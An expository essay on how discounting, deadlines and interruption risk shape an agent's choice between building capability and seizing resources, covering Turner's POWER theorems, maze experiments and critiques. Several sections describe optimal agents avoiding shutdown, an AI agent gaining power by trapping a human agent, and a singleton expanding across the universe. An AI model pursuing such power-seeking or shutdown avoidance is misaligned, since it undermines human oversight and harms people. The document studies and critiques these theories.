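# Planning Horizon and Discounting in the Choice Between Building Capability and Seizing Resources

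## Taking what exists or building first, and the arithmetic of the choice

An agent that expects to act for some time can take resources that already exist, or it can first get better at acquiring them and collect later. Economists, decision theorists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards) study this choice. In their models, the better option depends mostly on how much the agent values later rewards, how long it has, and how likely something is to interrupt it.

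Suppose a mining robot is beside a deposit of ore. It can start digging at once with hand tools and extract one load per step, or it can spend ten steps building a drill, digging nothing in the meantime, and then extract three loads per step. Digging now is *capture*, which means taking control of resources that already exist, for use now or later. Building the drill is *capability investment*, which means spending time or resources now on technology, skill or equipment that increases what the agent can do later. The arithmetic is the same whether the ore is unclaimed or belongs to somebody else, though the risks usually differ.

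In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on the motives of artificial agents, Bostrom (2012) describes better technology, at its simplest, as a more efficient way to turn given inputs into valued outputs. He counts both technology and resources as convergent instrumental goals, meaning they are useful for a wide range of final goals. He adds that, beyond obtaining a technology, an agent must put effort into learning to use it and fitting it to the tools it already has. The robot's ten steps should include all of this work.

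Two common beliefs about this choice hold only under certain conditions. The first is that patient agents prefer building to seizing, and the second is that short-sighted agents have no drive to build capability. Both seem to follow from the meanings of "patient" and "short-sighted", but they depend on further conditions, many of which can be found with simple algebra.

### Four meanings of "horizon"

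The usual formal model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a fixed set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. For the robot, the state is how much of the drill it has finished. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy depends on the reward. To compare states without fixing one reward, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner defined POWER as the normalized best value an agent can get from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

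Within this setting people use "horizon" for at least four different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The *discount factor*, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. A load of ore k steps away is therefore worth γ^k of a load now. A load ten steps away is worth about 0.60 at γ = 0.95, but only about a thousandth at γ = 0.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent with γ close to zero short-sighted. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks. It equals 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The weights never reach zero, so discounting alone does not set a cutoff after which rewards stop counting.

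A *deadline* is the step after which nothing counts for the agent, such as the end of a task or training episode. An agent with a deadline might not discount at all before it, valuing the last step as highly as the first.

*Lookahead* is how many steps ahead an agent can work out consequences, regardless of what it values. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, shows that maximizing reward over the next h steps can describe either a deadline or limited lookahead. An agent with a deadline plans for h steps, then for h−1, and finally for one. In what engineers call receding-horizon control, the agent instead plans afresh for h steps every time, so h limits only how far it looks. A robot with a lookahead of eight steps never finds out that the drill is worthwhile, even at γ = 0.999. It digs by hand as an impatient robot would, but changing its behavior would take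 better planning rather than more patience.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* raises the problem that an agent whose planning window moves along with it can also make plans it never carries out. If the sale price of a stockpile of ore rises by a fixed amount every step, an agent that looks twenty steps ahead plans to sell at the end of those twenty steps. But with each step the end of the window moves one step later, and the planned sale moves with it, so the agent never sells.

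The newest meaning comes from measuring AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. METR stresses that this measures difficulty, not how long a system can act alone. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the figures for 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human work, but get steadily harder beyond that. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models finish tasks of about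 a human work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models are still less reliable on longer tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's coding agents in October was 46% on research tasks of two to four hours of human work and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

None of these figures gives a discount factor. A system that can do a week's work may give no weight to outcomes past the current minute, and failing a ten-minute task doesn't show that a system discounts the future at all.

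The term *myopic agent* is also ambiguous. It can mean an agent that counts only the reward of the current step or only that of the current episode, and these differ greatly when an episode lasts ten thousand steps.

### The break-even discount factor

The models from here on are illustrations that show which quantities affect the choice and in which direction. Their numbers don't describe any real robot, firm or AI system, and the models leave out many things, most importantly rivals.

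Let capture pay r per step from now on. With discounting, the whole stream is worth

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1−γ).

Building pays nothing for τ steps and then m·r per step, so its stream is worth γ^τ·m·r/(1−γ). The factor r/(1−γ) stands on both sides and cancels. Building wins if

m·γ^τ > 1, that is, γ > m^(−1/τ).

The right-hand side is the *break-even discount factor*, the value of γ at which building first and capturing now are worth the same. It depends only on the multiple m and the delay τ, not on the richness of the deposit, r.

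For the robot, m = 3 and τ = 10, so the break-even discount factor is about 0.896. If the drill takes fifty steps to build instead of ten, it rises to about 0.978. An agent with γ = 0.95 will therefore build the ten-step drill but dig by hand rather than build the fifty-step one, so whether it counts as patient depends on the project. The same rule gives the longest delay an agent will accept for a given multiple, which is about 109 steps when γ = 0.99 and m = 3. Every discount factor below 1 sets such a limit, so the agent will reject some worthwhile projects because they take too long.

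The break-even rule can be checked against an example in Kaelbling and colleagues' survey. An agent chooses once among three paths, which give a reward of 2 per step after a delay of two steps, 10 per step after five, and 11 per step after six. At γ = 0.9 the paths are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly best. The margin is small because 0.9 is just below the break-even value for the second and third paths. Moving from 10 to 11 multiplies the reward by 1.1 and takes one extra step, so that value is 1/1.1, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.2 the first path is best. For every γ above the break-even value the third path is best, so taking it is the *Blackwell-optimal policy*, meaning the policy that stays optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

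An agent's skill affects the choice by changing the chance that the project works. Suppose building the drill is a task exactly at the robot's 50% time horizon, so the robot succeeds half the time, and after a failure it goes back to hand tools, having lost ten steps. The expected multiple then falls from 3 to 2, and the break-even discount factor rises from 0.896 to about 0.933. A more capable agent can therefore choose to build when an equally patient but less capable one would seize existing resources.

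The rule also assumes that the ore never runs out, and its conclusion depends heavily on this. If the deposit holds 30 loads, the robot empties it by hand in 30 steps; with the drill, it starts at step 10 and finishes at step 20. With x = γ^10 and values in units of r/(1−γ), capture is worth 1−x³ and building is worth 3x(1−x). The difference is (1−x)³, which is positive for every γ below 1, so the drill isn't worthwhile here however patient the agent is. An agent with γ = 1 would be indifferent, since it gets 30 loads either way and does not mind when. If the deposit holds 60 loads, building wins again once γ passes roughly 0.91. A patient agent therefore benefits from a better tool only if there is enough ore left to use it on.

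### A deadline in place of discounting

Now let the agent value every step equally until a deadline H and nothing afterwards. Capture yields r·H. Building yields m·r for the H−τ steps that remain once the drill is ready. Building wins if m(H−τ) > H, which rearranges to

H > τ·m/(m−1).

With m = 3 and τ = 10, the agent needs more than 15 steps for building to yield more than digging. At exactly 15, it spends ten steps building, and the remaining five, at triple rate, only match what fifteen steps of digging would have brought. A modest improvement needs far longer. If the drill raises output by a fifth, so that m = 1.2, the threshold is 60 steps, because the agent loses ten loads while building and then makes up only 0.2 loads per step.

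An agent that cares only about its current episode is myopic by the usual definition, yet it builds the drill in any episode longer than 15 steps. Its behavior also changes as time runs out. It starts on the drill with 100 steps left, but if it has not started by the time 15 remain, it no longer gains by doing so. Kaelbling and colleagues recommend the finite-horizon model for systems with a hard deadline and note that the best policy may change as the remaining lifetime shrinks. An agent that only discounts shows no such change, because the future it faces is the same at every step.

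Discounting and a deadline can act together. Building then wins if

m·γ^τ > 1 + (m−1)·γ^H.

At γ = 0.95, the robot needs 18 steps for the drill to be worthwhile, while an undiscounted agent needs 16. When H is very large, the last term approaches zero and the condition reduces to the earlier rule.

### The risk of interruption

Few agents know their deadline. A miner may break down or lose its license, or someone else may get to the ore first. The *hazard rate* h is the chance per step that something stops the agent or takes the reward away. The chance of getting through k steps is (1−h)^k, so a reward k steps away is worth γ^k·(1−h)^k times its undiscounted value. γ(1−h) therefore replaces γ in every formula above that has no deadline.

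The substitution works because a constant risk and a constant discount have the same mathematical form. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that discounting suits a process that ends with probability 1−γ at each step, such as a robot that can break down. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) states the equivalence in continuous time. If the hazard rate λ is known and constant, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which is ordinary discounting with γ = e^(−λ).

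A small risk can reverse the choice. At γ = 0.95 the robot builds, since 3 × 0.95^10 is about 1.80. A hazard of 6% per step lowers the effective discount factor to 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893, just under the break-even value of 0.896. The robot then digs by hand, since 3 × 0.893^10 is about 0.97. Even an agent with no impatience will not build the ten-step drill if the hazard exceeds 10.4% per step, or a fifty-step drill if it exceeds 2.2%.

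The same inequality, m·(γ(1−h))^τ > 1, covers two different dangers. In one, a breakdown ends everything, whichever plan the robot has chosen. In the other, the robot is safe, but a rival may take the unclaimed deposit during the ten steps of building, while digging by hand secures the claim at once.

An observer therefore cannot tell from the robot's digging whether it is impatient or in danger. The difference matters because making the mine safer would lead the endangered robot to build first, but would not change the behavior of a robot whose γ is inherently 0.893.

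The result changes if the agent does not know the hazard. Fedus and colleagues, building on earlier work by Sozou, show that when the agent's belief over possible hazards is an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1+kt). This is hyperbolic discounting, which falls steeply at first and more slowly later. If the robot has this kind of uncertainty, with the same average hazard as before and γ still at 0.95, capture is worth about 11.4r and building about 14.7r, so building the drill is again the better choice. The comparison depends mostly on the cases where the true hazard is low, because the mine then runs for a long time and the drill is far better. If the hazard is high, both plans end soon and the choice makes little difference.

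### Capturing in order to build

So far the robot has had to choose between the ore and the drill, but often it can have one and then the other. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* mentions a standard economic point, that early rewards are preferable because their owner can invest them. This applies to ore as well as to money.

Suppose two steps of digging give the robot enough ore to buy parts, and the parts cut the work on the drill from ten steps to five. The robot spends all that ore on the project and gets no reward from it. Its drill is ready after seven steps, so this plan is worth γ^7·m·r/(1−γ). This plan beats building from scratch for every γ between 0 and 1, because γ^7 is larger than γ^10. The table gives the value of each plan in loads of ore, with r = 1 and m = 3.

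| Effective discount factor | Capture only | Build from scratch | Capture for two steps, then build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.87 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| 0.893 (γ = 0.95 with a 6% hazard) | 9.3 | 9.0 | 12.7 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 35.9 | 41.9 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 271.3 | 279.6 |

Every agent patient enough to build from scratch, including the most patient one in the table, prefers to capture resources first, so patience need not mean leaving resources alone. The mixed plan also leads some agents to build that otherwise never would. It breaks even with pure capture at γ = 3^(−1/7), about 0.855, so a robot with γ = 0.87, which is too impatient to build from scratch, digs for two steps and then builds. During those two steps, its behavior is indistinguishable from that of a robot that plans to dig forever.

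Risk can be a separate reason to follow the same sequence. In the earlier case, a rival takes the unclaimed deposit with probability 6% per step. Suppose the robot can fence it off in one step, after which nobody else can take it. At γ = 0.95, digging by hand is worth 20 loads, building beside an unfenced deposit is worth about 19.3, and fencing first and then building for ten steps is worth about 34.1. The fence removes the risk that made building worse than digging by hand, but it does not make the drill faster to build. A robot gains from the fence only if it is patient enough to want the drill.

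All this depends on the capture being useful to the project. If two steps of digging save only one step of work, digging first delays the drill from step 10 to step 11, so an agent patient enough to build starts on it at once. If the ore also counts as a reward in its own right, however, agents with γ between about 0.885 and 0.958 still dig first, because two early loads are worth more to them than getting the drill one step sooner. Those above 0.958 leave the deposit alone until the drill is ready. Here greater patience does mean more building and less taking, at least for the first ten steps.

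## Small decision graphs in which patience changes which option gives more power

The mining robot had a single known goal, so we could compare its plans by adding up loads of ore. An observer often doesn't know what an agent wants, but can still use Turner's POWER measure, which averages over many possible goals, to compare whether building or capturing would leave the agent better placed. In small examples, calculating POWER takes only a few lines of algebra, and in some of them the option that leaves the agent better placed changes with the discount factor.

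### How to compute POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from an MDP without its rewards and then assign rewards to its states at random. The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The remaining total grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor (1−γ)/γ rescales it to a reward per step. Empowerment, an older measure of control, covers a fixed number of future steps, which someone has to choose, whereas in POWER the discount factor sets the planning horizon.

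Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can move to either of two lasting options, meaning states where it can remain forever, it picks the better one, and the higher of two draws averages 2/3. With three lasting options the average is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n+1).

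### Two options now or three after a wait

A 2020 version of the paper compares two states, called quick and slow here. From the quick state, the agent can move immediately to either of two lasting options. From the slow state, it must first pass through a waiting state and can then choose among three. For the robot, the quick state is like taking over two deposits that are ready to mine, and the slow state is like spending a step on equipment that gives access to three others.

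At the quick state, the agent gets 2/3 per step on average, starting with its next move. The discounted total is γ/(1−γ) × 2/3, so POWER is 2/3 for every γ.

At the slow state the next step brings the reward of the waiting state, which averages 1/2. From the step after that, the agent gets the best of three draws forever. The total is

γ × 1/2 + γ²/(1−γ) × 3/4,

and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ gives

POWER = (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

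The slow state has more POWER when 1/2 + γ/4 > 2/3, or γ > 2/3. Its POWER is 0.625 at γ = 0.5 and 0.725 at γ = 0.9, while the quick state's is 0.667 at both.

The same steps work for k lasting options now against n options after d steps of waiting. The slow state has more POWER if

γ^d > (k−1)(n+1) / ((k+1)(n−1)).

This has the same form as the break-even rule for the drill, except that the reciprocal of the right-hand side replaces the multiple m. For two options against three, that reciprocal is 1.5.

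| Options now | Options later | Break-even γ, one step of waiting | Break-even γ, ten steps of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.960 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.340 | 0.898 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.904 | 0.990 |

Unlike the drill's multiple, this one has an upper limit. With two options available now, it can't exceed 3, because no reward is above 1 and the waiting state already gives an average reward of 1/2. An agent with γ below 1/3 therefore has more POWER at the quick state even if one step of waiting would give it a million options. Extra options also add less POWER when the agent already has many, so waiting for twenty options instead of having ten now takes more patience than waiting for three instead of having two.

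The threshold of 2/3 depends on the distribution of rewards as well as on the graph. If each state is instead worth 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the same algebra gives a threshold of 1/(2−p). When p = 0.1, the slow state has more POWER once γ exceeds about 0.53, because a third chance to find a rewarding state is valuable when such states are rare. When p = 0.9, γ must exceed about 0.91. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and give an extreme case in which the only state with any reward is a dead end, so the dead end has the most POWER.

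### Which results depend on patience

The 2020 version includes a proof that delay lowers POWER. If an agent has to take ℓ forced steps before it reaches a state with a real choice, its POWER at the start is

(1−γ^ℓ) × (average reward) + γ^ℓ × (POWER of the later state).

The slow state is the case ℓ = 1. The later state's POWER is never below the average reward, so a forced wait can't increase POWER, and the loss from waiting shrinks as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, an agent ten steps away from its choice still has about 90% of the choice's advantage over the average reward.

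According to another theorem in that version, an optimal policy can change with γ only where the agent can delay gratification, accepting less now for more later. If an agent can get from any state to any other in one step, it has no such trade to make. It goes straight to the best state and stays there, whether γ is 0.1 or 0.99, so we couldn't tell which of two agents was more patient by watching them.

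POWER compares positions, but an agent chooses between actions according to its own reward function. Suppose one action leads to the quick state and the other to the slow state. At γ = 0, the agent cares only about the next state's reward. The two possible rewards come from the same distribution, so each action is best for half of all reward functions. This is why the 2020 version finds no instrumental convergence at γ = 0 when rewards are independent and identically distributed, because no next state is then useful for more goals than any other.

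As γ approaches 1, the best choice comes to depend only on where the agent ends up. The fork leads to five lasting options, each equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the slow branch, so taking that branch is optimal for three-fifths of reward functions. The general theorems are stated in terms of cycles, which are sets of states that an agent can keep visiting forever. A lasting option is the simplest kind of cycle. Agents with γ close to 1 tend to go where they can reach more cycles.

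As γ increases, the share of reward functions that favor the slow branch first falls below 1/2, then rises to 3/5. For small γ it is roughly 1/2 − γ/6, because one step past the fork the quick branch offers the better of two states, worth 2/3 on average, while the slow branch offers only the waiting state, worth 1/2 on average. A slightly patient agent is therefore less likely to take the slow branch than an agent with no patience.

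The final version of the paper separates results that hold at every γ from results about γ = 1. The results for every γ require the options at one state to contain a relabeled copy of the options at another. The state with the larger set then has at least as much POWER as the other for most distributions of reward, and a similar theorem covers actions. "Most" here means that if we swap any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions will favor the larger set as the smaller one.

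A copy must match the original step by step, including its timing. The quick state reaches a lasting option after one move and the slow state after two, so neither contains a copy of the other, and the theorems that hold for every γ don't apply. Choices between capture and capability investment will usually have the same mismatch in timing, because building capability takes longer than capture.

For γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, Turner and colleagues can ignore timing and compare only the cycles the agent can reach. For most reward distributions, moving toward three lasting options is then better than moving toward two, however long they take to reach. Turner and colleagues also show that such agents tend not to end up in any one lasting state. Models often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, and in those models most reward functions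 make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, reward functions tend to make it optimal not to walk into a ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

POWER changes continuously with γ, so a strict ranking at γ = 1 also holds for every γ close enough to 1. How close depends on the project. In the two-against-three example, γ must be above 0.667 with one step of waiting and above 0.960 with ten. The paper leaves to future work whether its results about which action is optimal, rather than which position has more POWER, also extend from γ = 1 to γ near 1. It also only conjectures that, with γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorems are about keeping options open, so they don't show that patient agents capture resources.

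The option with more POWER is not always optimal for most reward functions. In one of the paper's graphs, at γ = 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. This can happen because POWER averages over reward functions, so a large gain under a few of them can outweigh a small loss under many.

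### Short-term and long-term POWER

Turner (2022) suggests in the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that greedier optimal policies might accumulate short-term POWER (computed with γ near 0), while Blackwell-optimal policies might accumulate long-term POWER (computed with γ near 1). Turner illustrates this possibility with an example but does not prove it for optimal policies in general.

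When actions are deterministic and rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, the state with the most short-term POWER (γ = 0) is the one with the most possible next states. In Turner's example, an agent can stay where it is, go up or go down. Going down leads to more POWER than going up when γ is near 0, but going up leads to more when γ is near 1.

This is consistent with the finding that nothing is instrumentally convergent at γ = 0, because an agent with γ exactly 0 doesn't value its next move and so gains nothing from having a wide choice there. The incentive to seek short-term POWER appears only once γ is above 0, and it is weak at first. At the fork, this incentive is γ/6, the amount by which the slow branch falls behind, because the two branches differ by 1/6 in short-term POWER. A short-sighted agent can thus have a reason to improve its position, provided that the benefit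 comes almost immediately.

At γ = 1, if an agent can stay put, doing so leads to at least as much POWER as any other action. Turner concludes that such an agent can't expect any action to increase its POWER. The robot therefore has as much POWER before it builds the drill as afterwards, provided that it can still build one, because at γ = 1 a delay of ten steps makes no difference. It can lose POWER, though, if something permanently cuts it off from the drill or the ore.

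Below γ = 1, a similar rule holds approximately. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step each way, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1−γ times the range of possible rewards. At γ = 0.99, that is 1% of the range. A patient agent therefore gains little POWER by capturing something that will still be one step away later, and perhaps much more by capturing something it could otherwise lose for good.

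An agent that gathers POWER uses it as a means to other goals. Turner compares the agent to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it. The agent may move to a state with many options and then give up most of them to reach the one it wants.

### Mazes with one agent and with two

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER for mazes on a grid. The agent can move to a neighboring open cell or stay where it is, and each cell has a random reward between 0 and 1. For each sampled set of rewards, Harris found the optimal policy by value iteration, a standard algorithm that requires a complete description of the maze. The results therefore concern ideal agents rather than systems that learn from experience.

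One maze has 31 open cells on a 7×7 grid. At γ = 0.01, a cell's POWER depends almost entirely on how many cells the agent can occupy next. A dead end offers two (staying or backing out), a corridor three and a typical junction four. By the best-of-n rule, their POWER should be close to 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80, and Harris found that all junctions scored about the same. As he raised γ from 0.01 to 0.99, the highest values moved from the local junctions to the center of the maze. The agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the far corner from one outlying junction, but can reach any cell within 7 steps from a central one. A 220-cell grid showed the same pattern.

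Harris describes this as POWER concentrating in fewer states as the planning horizon grows, and takes it as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete for those states. He notes that the concentration is relative, because he scaled the colors on his maps separately for each γ. By Turner's bound, neighboring cells differ in POWER by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, so a cell seven steps from the center can be at most 0.07 below it. At γ = 0.01, the gap between a dead end and a junction is about 0.13.

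The far-sighted agent still has more total reward at stake, because its advantage lasts. A POWER difference of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 is worth about one unit of discounted reward, while a difference of 0.13 at γ = 0.01 is worth about a thousandth of a unit. The possibility of competition depends more on these totals than on the maps.

Harris adds that POWER always increases with γ. This is true in his mazes, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not in every graph. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can either remain or alternate with a neighboring state in which it can't stay. The first state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1. A short-sighted agent gets the full benefit of a better neighbor on its next move, but a patient agent also gives weight to later steps, and it can be in that neighbor only every other step.

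Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents in the 31-cell maze. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI system. Agent H first learned its best policies alone. The experimenters then froze those policies, and Agent A learned its best response. The two agents' rewards were statistically independent, so neither had a direct interest in helping or harming the other. The experimenters computed both agents' POWER for every pair of positions, then the correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that positions that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

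| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a cell reduces the conflict between them when they are short-sighted. Agents standing side by side limit each other's next moves, so both have less POWER there and both do better by keeping apart. In one such position, the rule lowered Agent H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640.

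For far-sighted agents, the same rule increases the conflict. Agent A has its highest POWER where it can trap Agent H in a dead-end corridor, presumably because a trapped agent can't obstruct it. Harris and simonsdsuo say signs of this appeared rather abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they report this as an anecdote, without data. In a reply to a reader, Harris explained that Agent A values being able to block the corridor but prefers keeping its own options open to standing at the entrance.

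In this maze, patience makes control over a bottleneck more valuable, which counts against the belief that patient agents have little interest in seizing things. But the agents have nothing to build, so the experiment can't show whether they would prefer building or seizing. It doesn't show that patience produces more conflict overall either, since the correlation is −0.45 at both discount factors with the no-sharing rule, and the short-sighted agents are more opposed without it. The setup also favors Agent A, because Agent H never adapts to Agent A.

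### Inventions on a list made in advance

All these models have a fixed set of states, so whoever draws the graph must list every invention in advance. Building a capability means moving to a state already in the graph. The models can show how long a project takes and what it gives access to, but they can't represent research whose results nobody can yet describe. They also assume that the agent knows the whole graph and computes the best path through it.

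The thresholds depend on how finely the modeler divides the map. If each of the three deposits behind the waiting state were split in two, and each half had its own independent reward, there would be six lasting options instead of three. The break-even discount factor would fall from 0.667 to 0.467, even though the robot's equipment would be the same. If instead the third option were an exact duplicate of the second, with the same reward, the slow state would offer only the best of two draws after a wait, and it would have less POWER than the quick state for every γ below 1.

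An appendix to the paper by Turner and colleagues relaxes the assumption that the agent knows its map. It defines POWER using the best policies the agent has found so far. Their example has five final states, two of which can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number, so the agent is very unlikely to discover them by trial and error. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 once it has learned to reach all five.

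The agent's POWER thus rises through learning alone, without a change of position, which is closer to what capability investment usually means. Learning also changes which branch the agent should choose. One branch has two easy final states, and the other has one easy state and the two hidden ones. The first branch is better until the agent learns about the hidden states, when the second becomes better. However, the modeler specifies the hidden states in advance, and the example includes no penalty for time spent learning, so it doesn't show how patient an agent must be before learning is worthwhile.

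Turner and colleagues study optimal agents, but they write that learned policies are rarely optimal, that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. The thesis extends some of the results to a wider class of decision-makers, those that can be redirected toward different outcomes by changing their parameters. A caution in *The Veto Variable* (2026) also applies to these extended results, which describe tendencies across possible goals rather than facts about a particular agent. The same paper cites Turner's argument that trained policies don't optimize reward. If that is right, the γ in a training algorithm need not be the discount factor of the trained system.

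### From most goals to a particular agent

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines whether such theorems support the claim that AI agents would permanently disempower humanity. He discusses Turner and colleagues' work and an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent allocates resources among regions. His most relevant objection here is that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and showing that agents would take resources away from people requires a further argument. Turner and colleagues likewise present resource accumulation only as a conjecture.

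Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who choose reward functions deliberately. He thinks the theorems model agents that have little moral understanding and are clever enough to overpower humanity, yet simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe. He also argues that some of the dangers in the models have easy technical fixes.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) develops the last point with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep forever but can never leave. By the same counting of options, most reward functions now favor entering Dreamland. If defenders of the theorems accept this, they have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the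 same, then counting states was never a good guide, and the fact that shutdown is only one state matters little.

The duplicate deposit raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. One reply is to use a reward distribution that gives similar states similar rewards. POWER is still well defined, but the result then depends on someone's judgment about which outcomes really differ.

The 2026 paper also objects to the word "most". Suppose an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and no other state more than 2. It will shut itself down, even though most ways of swapping its values around would lead it to avoid shutdown. The swapped versions matter only if training could easily have produced one of them. Thorstad compares this to his own values, which put helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. The reverse ranking is possible in principle, but he doesn't think he came close to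 having it.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers try to specify good reward functions but may find it hard to avoid ones that create an incentive for harmful power-seeking. The objection is strong against using the theorems to forecast what a given system will do. It doesn't affect the algebra of the quick and slow states, which explicitly averages over goals, but averaging over the goals that training actually produces could move the threshold.

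Thorstad's summary overstates how one result holds across discount factors. In the graph that both of his papers discuss, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, and he writes that most reward functions rank either room above shutdown at every discount factor γ. But the agent reaches a lasting state after one move if it shuts down and after two if it enters a room. The rooms therefore contain no step-by-step copy of shutdown, so the theorem that holds for every γ doesn't cover the comparison. Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown is for γ = 1.

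In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers it too specific to assume that agents want to maximize discounted sums of rewards, so he assigns utilities only to final outcomes. His agents reach these outcomes by moving through a decision tree of choices and chance events. An agent's power at any point is the range of lotteries (sets of probabilities over final outcomes) it can bring about. Tarsney then asks how an agent with randomly generated utilities would choose between two positions.

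If one position offers every lottery that a second does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the second's range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power roughly might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. If the first offers only a relabeled copy of the second's lotteries plus some more, the agent is at least as likely to choose the first as the second, but not always more likely.

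Tarsney shows the last point with three outcomes. The first path leads to a lottery that gives them probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The second path offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second path gives more power in this sense because it contains a relabeled copy of the first path's lottery and an additional one. But compared with the first path, both of its lotteries only move probability from the first outcome to the second. The agent therefore prefers the second path exactly when it likes the second outcome better than the first, which is half the time.

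Without discounting, a wait lowers an option's value only if it changes the final outcome. If the lasting options at the fork are final outcomes and no two have the same utility, a random agent takes the slow branch three times in five however long the wait, so there is no longer a threshold at γ = 2/3.

The risk of interruption remains, because it is a chance event in the tree. Suppose that with probability p something stops the agent during the wait and leaves it with another outcome of average utility. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the slow branch is worth (1−p) × 3/4 + p × 1/2 on average and the quick one 2/3, so the slow branch is better if p is below 1/3. The formula is the same as before with 1−p in place of γ, just as the hazard rate acted like discounting for the robot.

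However, this comparison needs an assumption about how utilities are distributed. For any p above 0, neither branch's lotteries contain a relabeled copy of the other's, so none of Tarsney's three relations ranks the two branches. Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options. He expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Ordinary choices between building and capturing open some possibilities and close others, so predicting them usually requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

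## A lone powerful agent with no rivals and no deadline

Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for agents that could gain near-absolute power. Bostrom describes such an agent, a superintelligent singleton. It is far more capable than any human and faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition, so it can determine global policy on its own. Nobody will take the ore while this agent builds its drill, and it has no deadline. Its own discount factor, an accident, or a goal that building doesn't serve could still keep it from building.

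### Technology first, then nearly free resources

Bostrom thinks a singleton would have instrumental reason to perfect any technology that helps it shape the world as it prefers. These would probably include molecular manufacturing and von Neumann probes, which are spaceships that repair and copy themselves. He expects it to gather resources for much the same reason. With mature technology it could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup systems and defenses.

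In Bostrom's account the technology comes first, because it determines what resources are good for and how hard they are to acquire. Once the agent can build a self-copying probe, it can gradually colonize much of the reachable universe by building and launching a single probe that works. Even weak reasons are then enough to justify expanding. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that plan for the planet and defenses that protect it. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had really made 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do with the resources. Without such technology, Bostrom says, agents may often find that investing anything in acquiring more resources isn't worthwhile.

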